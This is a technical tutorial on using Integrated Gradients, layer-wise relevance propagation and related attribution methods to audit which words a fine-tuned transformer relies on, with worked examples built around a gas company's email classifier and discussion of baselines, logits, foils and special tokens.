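# Using Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation to audit what a fine-tuned transformer relies on

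## What it means for a fine-tuned model to rely on a word

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output in terms of its input. They take one output, such as the score for "spam", and divide it among the words of the text, giving each word an attribution score. Auditors use these scores to find the words that influence a model, especially words that should not. Two of the most common methods are Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Both work on transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Ranking words with either method is fairly easy, but interpreting the ranking is harder because "the model relies on this word" can mean several different things.

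### From text to prediction

A transformer works on numbers, so a program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds to every token's vector a weighted sum of information from other tokens, and the network computes new weights for every text. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" can contain information from a nearby "river" or "loan". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication produces one unbounded number, a logit, for each possible output, and the softmax function turns the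 logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Developers first pretrain a transformer to predict missing or following words in a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of one task. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the widely used transformer of that name, describes how to fine-tune a classifier. Developers place a special token before the text, feed that token's final vector into a new output layer with one logit per class, and train all the network's parameters on labelled examples. A model fine-tuned to generate text keeps its original output layer, which has one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Developers train it on prompts paired with the answers they want, and it writes its answer one token at a time.

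Fine-tuned classifiers are still useful for sorting text into fixed categories. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found them at least as accurate as a prompted large language model, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a gas company fine-tunes a classifier to sort customer emails into "urgent" and "routine". While the company was collecting training emails, its telephone desk passed on emergencies by email, and each of those emails began with the word "forwarded". The classifier gets 96% of the held-out test emails right, but it may have learned to recognise "forwarded" rather than gas leaks. Recognising either would work equally well on the test emails, which come from the same months and the same telephone desk. If the company then replaces its phone system and the forwarding stops, a classifier that relies on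 "forwarded" will label a customer's direct email about a smell of gas as routine.

The word "forwarded" is a shortcut here, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. A network could therefore classify the pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A test set from the same source cannot distinguish these rules, because all three fit it equally well. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other corners.

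Text classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in the words they rely on. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, trained a linear word-counting classifier and a convolutional neural network to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics, with accuracies of 80.10% and 80.19% respectively. The linear classifier's twenty highest-scoring words for the space group included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho", while the network's top words were about space. "Henry" scored high because 79.1% of its 201 occurrences in the training posts happened to be in the space group.

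Generative models also learn shortcuts. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) altered the training data for a multiple-choice exam so that option C was correct 75% of the time. Validation accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% without the alteration.

### Three claims that audits confuse

An auditor who writes that the email classifier "relies on *forwarded*" could have evidence for any of these:

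- In the training emails, "forwarded" predicts the label "urgent".
- An attribution method gives "forwarded" a high score.
- Changing "forwarded" in an email changes the classifier's output.

None of them guarantees another. The gap between how well a word predicts a label in the data and how much the model uses that word is large enough to measure. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high in pairs with the word "never" as in pairs without it. This ratio describes MNLI and doesn't show whether any model trained on it uses the word.

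Ravuru and Srivastava took ten patterns that predict a label in the data and edited inputs to test whether two classifiers depended on them. BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on six. Both were trained on the same sentence pairs, so no statistic about the pairs could have revealed the difference. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10.01, far above that of "never" alone, but neither classifier depended on it.

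Inferring from a word's high score that changing the word would change the output requires the same care. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that most attribution methods compute a quantity relative to a chosen reference, and that interpreting it as the effect of an intervention requires further assumptions, which users rarely state. A high score for "forwarded" is a good reason to edit some emails and rerun the classifier, but it is not a substitute for that test.

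### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

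In an audit, a team that picks its attribution method by how sensible the highlights look will tend to pick one that hides shortcuts. Every engineer at the company will accept a method that highlights "gas" and "smell" in an urgent email, but some will suspect a bug in the method if it highlights "forwarded" instead.

Human judgement cannot settle which method is faithful either. Anyone who could judge that by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

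Researchers fall back on indirect tests of faithfulness, such as deleting the top-ranked words and seeing how the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

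### A classifier where "contribution" has one meaning

For one kind of model these difficulties nearly vanish. A linear bag-of-words classifier ignores word order. It counts each word, multiplies the count by a fixed weight, and adds everything up together with a constant b, the bias:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the count of word i and wᵢ its weight. Say the gas company uses such a classifier, with a bias of −1.0, and treats an email as urgent if f(x) is above zero. An email arrives: "Forwarded: gas smell near gas meter". ("Meter" has a negative weight because most emails about meters concern readings.)

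| Word | Count | Weight | Weight × count | f(x) without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forwarded | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| gas | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| smell | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| near | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| meter | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 3.3 |

The full email scores 3.7 − 1.0 = 2.7. Deleting "forwarded" lowers the score by 1.8, to 0.9. This drop is the word's leave-one-out score, the change in the output when every occurrence of a word is deleted. In this classifier, it equals weight times count for every word. When several words are deleted, their contributions add up. Deleting "forwarded" and both occurrences of "gas" lowers the score by 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6, to −0.9, and the classifier labels the email routine.

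The bias, however, belongs to no word, so somebody has to decide what to do with it. Arras and colleagues divided it equally among the words present, which here would lower every score by 0.2 and give "near" a score of −0.2 although its weight is zero. Scores can also add up to the output and still be misleading. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, warn against a rule that divides f(x) in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Applied to this email, the rule gives "meter" a score of +0.33. The scores sum to 2.7 as they should, yet deleting "meter" makes the model rate the email as more urgent.

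By this standard, the attribution method was right to mark the name "henry" as relevant in the newsgroup study. Apart from the share of the bias, the scores it gave for the linear classifier were the terms the classifier adds up to get its output. The explanation was faithful but implausible, and it exposed a flaw in the classifier.

### What interactions break

Suppose a model gives an email one point if it contains both "gas" and "smell", and zero otherwise. Its function is f = x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Deleting either word loses the whole point, so the leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1, which sum to twice the output. Sarpong and Commey work through this function with Integrated Gradients, which measures change from a reference input called the baseline. With an empty text as the baseline, each word gets ½. With a baseline that already contains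 "gas", "gas" gets 0 and "smell" gets 1. All these calculations are correct, but the scores differ because the point depends on both words together, and how it is divided between them depends on the method and baseline.

An auditor who tests words one at a time can miss a shortcut that relies on redundant words. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an email contains "forwarded", "fwd" or both, and 0 otherwise. In an email with both words, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0, even though deleting both words would reduce the output to 0. Integrated Gradients with an empty baseline gives each word a score of ½.

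Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved a general result behind these cases in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They considered five methods, including leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and a common form of LRP. They showed that the scores of every group of features, whatever its size, add up to the change in output from removing that group only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five methods give identical scores. Intuitively, this is because a twenty-word email has more than a million possible subsets of words to delete, but an attribution has only twenty scores to describe the effects. In their experiments, a very shallow network for film reviews came close to the linear case, and the methods agreed on it.

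In a transformer, each word's contribution depends on the other words. An attention layer updates token i with a sum of terms aᵢⱼxⱼW over the tokens j, where xⱼ is the vector of token j, W is a learned matrix, and the weights aᵢⱼ also depend on the tokens. Deleting a word therefore removes its own term and changes the weights on the others. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of contributions among the assumptions behind every heat map of highlighted words. For a transformer, this assumption is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the model and the text.

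### One text, many texts, and the main methods

All the scores above are local attributions: they concern one output on one text. Global attribution describes a model's behaviour over a corpus, most often through a ranking of words by their combined local scores. The combining can mislead by itself. In the linear newsgroup classifier of Arras and colleagues, "she" was the twentieth most relevant word for medicine, because they ranked words by their highest score in any post, and one medical post used "she" 18 times. (Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" differently, for the effect of a tiny change in the input and the effect of a feature measured against a baseline.)

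The methods an auditor is likely to meet differ in how they get the local scores:

- Raw gradients measure how fast the output changes when the numbers in a token's embedding move slightly.
- Gradient times input multiplies that rate of change by the embedding itself, as the linear classifier multiplies weight by count.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
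- LRP starts from the output and passes it backward through the network, dividing it at each layer by fixed rules until it reaches the tokens.
- LIME deletes random sets of words from the text, records the outputs, and fits a small linear model to them.
- SHAP estimates a word's average effect on the output over all the orders in which one could add the words of the text to a reference input.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. The paper starts from the practice of debugging linear models by inspecting each coefficient multiplied by its feature value. In a deep network, the gradient is the natural substitute for the coefficient, but it fails wherever the output has levelled off. The paper gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so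 x gets no credit even though it alone produced the rise. Integrated Gradients restores the credit by averaging the gradient along the whole path from the baseline to x.

LRP is two years older than Integrated Gradients. Bach and colleagues devised it for image classifiers, where it assigned relevance to pixels instead of words. They defined it as a set of constraints, chiefly that the total relevance passed backward stays the same from layer to layer. Many different rules satisfy those constraints, so the name "LRP" alone does not specify a calculation. Arras and colleagues later applied the method to text with their newsgroup classifiers.

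## Choosing the output, the texts and the units to explain

Each of these methods divides one number among the words of one text. An auditor first has to choose the number and the texts, and decide how to turn the raw scores into scores for words. Any of these choices can change which word gets the highest score.

### Logit or probability

The explained output is the number that a method divides among the inputs. For a classifier, it can be the logit of a class or its probability. Probabilities are easier to read, but they saturate. Once a model is nearly certain, further evidence barely changes them. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example in which the logit is the sum of two inputs, x₁ + x₂. At the baseline, both inputs are 0 and the probability is 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability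 is practically 1, and x₁ gets the whole rise of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still practically 1, but each input gets 0.25. The score of x₁ has halved although its contribution to the logit has doubled. In an audit, "gas" would seem to matter least in the emails with the most other evidence of a leak.

The probability p of a class changes with that class's logit at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Integrated Gradients on a probability therefore gets most of its score from the part of the path where the model is undecided. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that this can sometimes help by damping gradients from the part where the output has levelled off, but that it is not a general solution. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests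 methods on models with a planted trigger, found that gradient-based and integration-based methods located the trigger better when applied to logits.

A different weakness of explaining a single logit is that adding the same amount to every logit can change the attribution scores while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered an image classifier so that it added to every logit a quantity computed from the top left corner of the picture. The predictions stayed the same, but heat maps based on one logit highlighted that corner instead. Such a shared term could also arise by accident, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so training would not remove it.

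Lerma and Lucas recommend explaining probabilities for this reason. The difference between two logits is a good default. It is as safe as probabilities, because the shared term cancels, and it avoids the saturation that softmax adds. In a two-class model it equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which fully determines the prediction.

### One class against another

With more than two classes, the auditor has to choose which two to compare. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses the terms "fact" for the outcome to explain and "foil" for the alternative. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation if the foil is not drinking, but a bad one if the foil is drinking tea.

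Suppose the gas company now sorts emails into "leak", "no supply" and "routine". The model labels the email "Forwarded: gas smell from boiler" as "leak". The table gives each word's attribution score for each logit. All three logits are zero for the baseline.

| Word | Leak | No supply | Routine | Leak − no supply | Leak − routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forwarded | 2.0 | 1.9 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
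| gas | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| smell | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| from | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| boiler | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 4.1 | 3.1 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

"Forwarded" has the highest score for the "leak" logit. When we explain why the model chose "leak" over "no supply", "smell" scores highest and "forwarded" scores close to zero, because the telephone desk forwards both kinds of emergency. When we explain why it chose "leak" over "routine", "forwarded" again scores far higher than any other word. An auditor who compared only the two emergency classes would miss that the model uses "forwarded" as a shortcut.

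The foil should therefore be a class that the suspected word might distinguish from the predicted class. An auditor who suspects no particular word can try every other class in turn. With Integrated Gradients this takes little computation, because the last two columns are simple subtractions. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting each word's mean score over all classes, which here gives "forwarded" 1.2 and "smell" 0.97.

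When the model is wrong, the most direct comparison is the predicted class minus the correct one. To rank words over many texts, however, the auditor should subtract the classes in the same order every time, such as "urgent" minus "routine", so that a positive score always means the same thing.

### Models that write their answer

A fine-tuned generator reads an instruction and an email, then writes "urgent" or "routine". If each label is a single token, the auditor can explain the difference between the two labels' logits at the answer position, which equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

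Comparing the chosen token with an alternative is especially useful here because the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and much of the evidence for any token is grammatical. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Methods that explain "barking" alone usually give the highest score to "from", the word just before it. Explaining why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and explaining why it chose "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop". On sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, contrastive scores matched the words that determine the grammar better than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. This test assumes that the model uses the words a grammarian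 would, so it partly measures plausibility.

Comparing first tokens fails if the labels are "gas leak" and "gas outage", because both begin with "gas". The auditor then needs the log-probability of the whole answer. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer tokens before it.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for a generator have no fixed meaning until the auditor has specified five things. For the email model, they could be:

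| What to specify | Choice for the email model |
|---|---|
| Model score | log-probability of "urgent" minus that of "routine" |
| What stays fixed | the instruction and the formatting tokens around it |
| Output | the answer token |
| Generation process | left to right, one token at a time |
| Features that can receive a score | the words of the email |

Fixed tokens remain in the input, but the method does not vary them, so they receive no score.

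Nguyen tested the effect of these choices by applying Integrated Gradients to the answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, gave to 120 factual questions. When all tokens could receive a score, the answer tokens the model had already written received 29% of the total absolute score and the question received 25%. The model wrote those answer tokens in response to the question, so their higher share doesn't show that the question mattered less. Nguyen calls the mistake of concluding that it did the self-attribution fallacy. Holding the earlier answer tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The five highest before and after had an average overlap of 0.56.

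The choice of score mattered about as much. The top five tokens for the logit and for the log-probability had an overlap of 0.60, and those for the log-probability and the probability only 0.43. At any single point, the gradient of the probability p is p times the gradient of log p, so raw gradients rank the tokens identically for both scores. But Integrated Gradients averages over a path along which p changes, so the two scores weight parts of the path differently and can rank the tokens differently.

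When a generated answer contains no label, an audit can use the scores from *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), which measure a token's influence on the whole distribution of possible next tokens or on the model's confidence. These scores have no sign, so they cannot show which answer a token makes more likely.

### Which texts to explain

Suppose the two-class email classifier has a test set of 2,000 emails, of which 400 are urgent. "Forwarded" appears in 350 of the urgent emails and 30 of the routine ones. A classifier that used only this word would misclassify 50 urgent and 30 routine emails, for an accuracy of 96%.

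A random sample of test emails shows which words usually have high scores. But most of the urgent emails in it contain both "forwarded" and a description of an emergency, and both push the output the same way. The 80 emails in which "forwarded" contradicts the label are much more informative, because a classifier that relies only on that word gets all of them wrong, while one that recognises emergencies gets most of them right. The auditor should check the accuracy on these emails first, since that needs no attribution method. The scores can then show which words outweighed the correct evidence. If the test set has too few such emails, the auditor can create more by editing others.

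The model's errors are a good place to look for unsuspected shortcuts, but they are not a representative sample. They include ambiguous and mislabelled emails, and a shortcut that always works on the test set causes no errors there. With a generator, it can also be hard to tell where an error begins. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would lead to a correct answer, and found a clear pair in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

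Data from another source can also reveal an unsuspected shortcut, as moving the stars and moons to other corners did. The gas company could test the model on emails sent after the phone system changed. It would look for a fall in accuracy, because "forwarded" cannot appear in a ranking of words from emails that no longer contain it. A change in the ranking is weaker evidence, since new topics and vocabulary would reorder the words even if the model used the same ones as before.

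### From dimensions to words

A token enters a transformer as an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Integrated Gradients and LRP give each number a score, and the auditor has to combine these scores into one per token. Adding the scores keeps the sign and the total, both of which are lost when taking a norm, such as the sum of the absolute values.

Suppose embeddings have only three dimensions, and one token has the scores 0.9, −0.7 and −0.4, while another has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their sums are −0.2 and 0.6, so the first token slightly opposes the output and the second supports it. Their L1 norms are 2.0 and 0.6, which rank the first token well above the second but don't show that it opposes the output.

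Norms can still be good at finding influential tokens. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied explanation methods to models' choices between a singular and a plural verb. For the smaller of two BERT models, the norm of the gradient ranked the verb's subject among the top two tokens in 78% of cases, compared with 29% for gradient times input, which uses a signed sum. For a small Llama 3 model, the figures were 28% and 37%, with chance at 24%. The two methods also differ in whether they multiply by the embedding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. For Integrated Gradients and LRP, the signed sum is the better choice because an auditor needs to know which class a word supports.

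The auditor then adds the token scores within each word to get a word score. If a tokenizer splits "forwarded" into "forward" and "ed", with scores of 1.1 and 0.7, the word's score is 1.8. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) adds token scores this way to compare fine-tuned versions of DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2. Averaging would give 0.9, lowering the word's score merely because the tokenizer split it. An auditor who ranks words by absolute score should take the absolute value after adding, so that pieces with opposite signs cancel.

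### Special tokens

Some of the score goes to tokens that are not words. BERT's input starts with [CLS], whose final vector feeds the classifier, and ends with [SEP]. The input to many generators starts with a beginning-of-text token. Later tokens often direct much of their attention to it although it carries no content, a pattern known as an attention sink. In Nguyen's experiment, formatting tokens received 36% of the total absolute score, much of it on the beginning-of-text token. *ADAG* (2026) found that this token received most of the attribution for neurons in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and excluded the token from its analysis.

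High attention does not always lead to a high score. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) found that connections to [SEP] in a fine-tuned BERT had large attention weights but small attribution scores. Scores also depend on the attribution method. In Arras and colleagues' verb examples, ALTI-Logit gave the beginning-of-text token a high score, while AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, concentrated its scores on the verb's subject.

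It is reasonable to leave special tokens out of a word ranking, but the auditor should first state their share of the total score. If the scores sum to 2.7 and the special tokens hold 1.5 of that, the words account for only 1.2, and rescaling the word scores to 100% would hide this. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) raises a similar objection to studies of attention that ignore special tokens. It argues that if the model uses these tokens, patterns among the remaining words are not enough to draw conclusions from.

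Removing the beginning-of-text token from the input may not solve the problem. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that models trained without one still form a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first. If the email comes first in such a model's input, that token is part of "forwarded", which could then get a high score because of its position. Putting a neutral word before the email and recomputing the scores would test this.

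### Auditing without the weights

Integrated Gradients needs gradients, and LRP needs the weights and intermediate values of every layer. Someone who can only query a model through an API has neither. If the API returns log-probabilities, they can delete words one at a time and compute leave-one-out scores. If it returns only text, comparing one answer before and after a deletion is weak evidence, because the model may give different answers to the same prompt.

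Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) for this situation. It works on one word at a time:

1. Another language model suggests a few synonyms for the word, and each synonym in turn replaces it in the prompt.
2. The auditor collects many answers, for instance 40, to the original prompt and to each changed prompt.
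3. An embedding model turns every answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
4. The auditor computes the energy distance, 2A − B − C. Here A is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the changed one, and B and C are the average distances within each group.
5. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups several hundred times. The share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

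If A is 0.30, B is 0.20 and C is 0.24, the energy distance is 0.16. The method averages the distances and p-values over the synonyms and all occurrences of the word. An email of 100 different words with three synonyms each would need 12,000 answers for the changed prompts alone.

The evidence for DBSA is thin. Rauba and colleagues present worked examples and vary the settings, but do not test the method on a model whose important words they already know. In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Word rankings also differed greatly between models, with a rank correlation of only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They interpret this as a real difference between the models, although noise in the scores would also lower the correlation.

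Replacing words with synonyms can also hide a shortcut. If the email model treats "relayed" like "forwarded", its answers don't change, and "forwarded" gets a score near zero however much the model relies on it. The energy distance also doesn't show whether a word makes the answer "urgent" more or less likely. When the model answers with a fixed label, an outsider can avoid both problems by deleting the word and counting how often the answer is "urgent" before and after.

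## Computing Integrated Gradients for text

An auditor who has the model's weights can use Integrated Gradients instead of sampling thousands of answers. The method takes a few dozen to a few hundred gradient computations per text. It produces positive and negative scores that add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on a baseline input. Choosing the baseline is the hardest part, because the scores are all relative to it.

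### The formula

Write F for the explained output, x for the actual input and x′ for the baseline. Both inputs are lists of numbers of the same length. Integrated Gradients gives the i-th number the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual text. The derivative is the rate at which F changes with xᵢ at one point on that line. The integral averages this rate over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance that xᵢ travels. A computer replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

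IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues criticise plain gradients using the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which levels off at x = 1. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 2 the gradient is 0. With a baseline of 0, the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path, where f(x) is still rising, and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the total increase in f(x) along the path.

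With five points, the sum uses the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The first two gradients are 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. With 25 points, the score is 0.96.

The scores of all the numbers in the input add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the change in F over each small step of the path is the sum of each number's movement times the rate at which F changes with that number. An auditor can use completeness to see that the score of 0.8 is wrong without knowing the correct score, because the total should be f(2) − f(0) = 1.

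### The procedure for a transformer

For the gas company's email classifier, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Split the email into tokens and look up their embeddings. The path has to run through embeddings because token numbers are arbitrary labels, and a point halfway between tokens 2,000 and 3,000 has nothing to do with either.
2. Choose a baseline embedding for every token that should receive a score. Leave special tokens, position information and any fixed instructions at their actual values.
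3. Build m blended versions of the email, moving all the scored embeddings 1/m of the way from baseline to actual value, then 2/m, and so on up to the actual email.
4. Run the model on each version, compute the explained output, such as the "urgent" logit minus the "routine" logit, and take its gradient with respect to every number in the embeddings.
5. Average the m gradients.
6. Multiply each average by the difference between the actual embedding and the baseline.
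7. Add the results within each token, keeping their signs.
8. Compare the total with F(x) − F(x′).

A token that keeps its actual value in the baseline has a difference of zero, so its score is zero. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, holds the prompt template fixed in this way and replaces only the user's words with padding tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for words that lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. It uses a baseline of zero for the whole input, and its code sets the gradients of the surrounding instructions to zero. This keeps the instructions out of the ranking, but they are still scaled up from zero along the path. The prompt's own scores are therefore computed partly from inputs with partially scaled instructions, and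 they no longer add up to F(x) − F(x′). Holding the instructions fixed at their actual values avoids both problems.

### How many steps

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′), usually expressed as a percentage of F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, the auditor increases the number of steps, m, and recomputes the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the gap within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

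Later measurements on fine-tuned transformers fall in the same range. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 steps on a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. They found little improvement in the gap beyond 300 steps and noted that short texts needed the larger step counts.

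The ranking of words often stabilizes with fewer steps than the gap does. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) explained a BERT sentiment classifier with 50 and then 250 steps, and the average gap fell from 0.304 to 0.055. To test whether the ranking had also improved, Enguehard masked the top 20% of words. The log-probability of the predicted class changed by −0.981 with 50 steps and −0.999 with 250, so the words ranked highest with 250 steps were only slightly more influential. Aghababaei and colleagues likewise saw almost no difference in such tests above 50 steps.

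It is reasonable to start with 50 steps and double the number for any text whose gap exceeds 5%. When F(x) and F(x′) are nearly equal, even a tiny error gives a huge percentage, so the auditor should look at the absolute gap instead. A small gap shows that the sum is close to the integral, but it is not evidence that the baseline was a sensible choice.

### One text, two baselines

Suppose a sentiment model computes F = g − 4gn, where g is 1 if "good" is present and 0 otherwise, and n is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. "Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores 1 − 4 = −3.

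With the all-zero baseline, g and n both equal α along the path. The rate of change with g is 1 − 4n = 1 − 4α, which averages to −1. The rate of change with n is −4g = −4α, which averages to −2. Since g and n each increase by 1 along the path, these averages are the two words' scores.

If the baseline is instead "good" without "not", the input for "good" stays the same along the path, so its attribution is 0. The rate for "not" is −4 along the whole path, so its attribution is −4.

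| Baseline | "good" | "not" | Sum | F(x) − F(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 − 0 |
| "good" without "not" | 0 | −4 | −4 | −3 − 1 |

Both rows are correct. With the empty baseline, the attributions divide the difference in the model's score between "not good" and a blank text. "Good" gets a negative attribution because, over most of the path, enough of "not" is present to reverse the effect of "good". An auditor who saw only the −1 might conclude that the model treats "good" as a negative word, although "good" alone raises the model's score. With the other baseline, the attributions measure the effect of negating "good", and all of it is assigned to "not".

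The step count matters here too. Ten evenly spaced points give −1.2 and −2.2, a gap of 0.4, because the formula above samples the end of each interval. Sampling the midpoints gives exactly −1 and −2.

Aghababaei and colleagues found something similar in real models, where "not" often took most of the score in negated phrases such as "not lazy". To make their highlights easier to read, they used a grammatical parser to group related words and added up the scores in each group. They also set a word's score to zero if its sign opposed the overall output. An audit should keep these scores, since a word that pushes against the prediction is also evidence about the model.

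Other paths satisfy completeness as well as the straight line does. Adding "good" first and then "not" gives "good" a score of 1 and "not" a score of −4. Adding "not" first gives "not" 0 and "good" −3. Both pairs sum to −3. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other researchers later found counterexamples to some of their uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the theory with four sets of conditions, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a certain class of methods. These arguments all assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

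### Choosing a baseline

For images, a black picture is a natural baseline. Text has no equally obvious blank, and auditors choose among several substitutes.

| Baseline | What the scores then explain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | the change as the embeddings grow from nothing | zero is not the embedding of any word |
| Padding token | the change from a text made of filler | the model normally ignores padding, so it has learned no meaning for it |
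| Mask token | the change from a text whose words are hidden | many generators have no mask token |
| Average embedding | the change from a text of "average" words | the average may lie far from every real word |
| Sample of real texts | the change from typical texts | the words of two texts don't line up |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents no importance at all. Enguehard objects to using the padding token because training doesn't fix its position relative to the words. It could lie close to a word with a definite meaning, and that word would then get too little credit. BERT's mask token replaced all kinds of words during pretraining, so Enguehard expects it to be about equally far from all of them.

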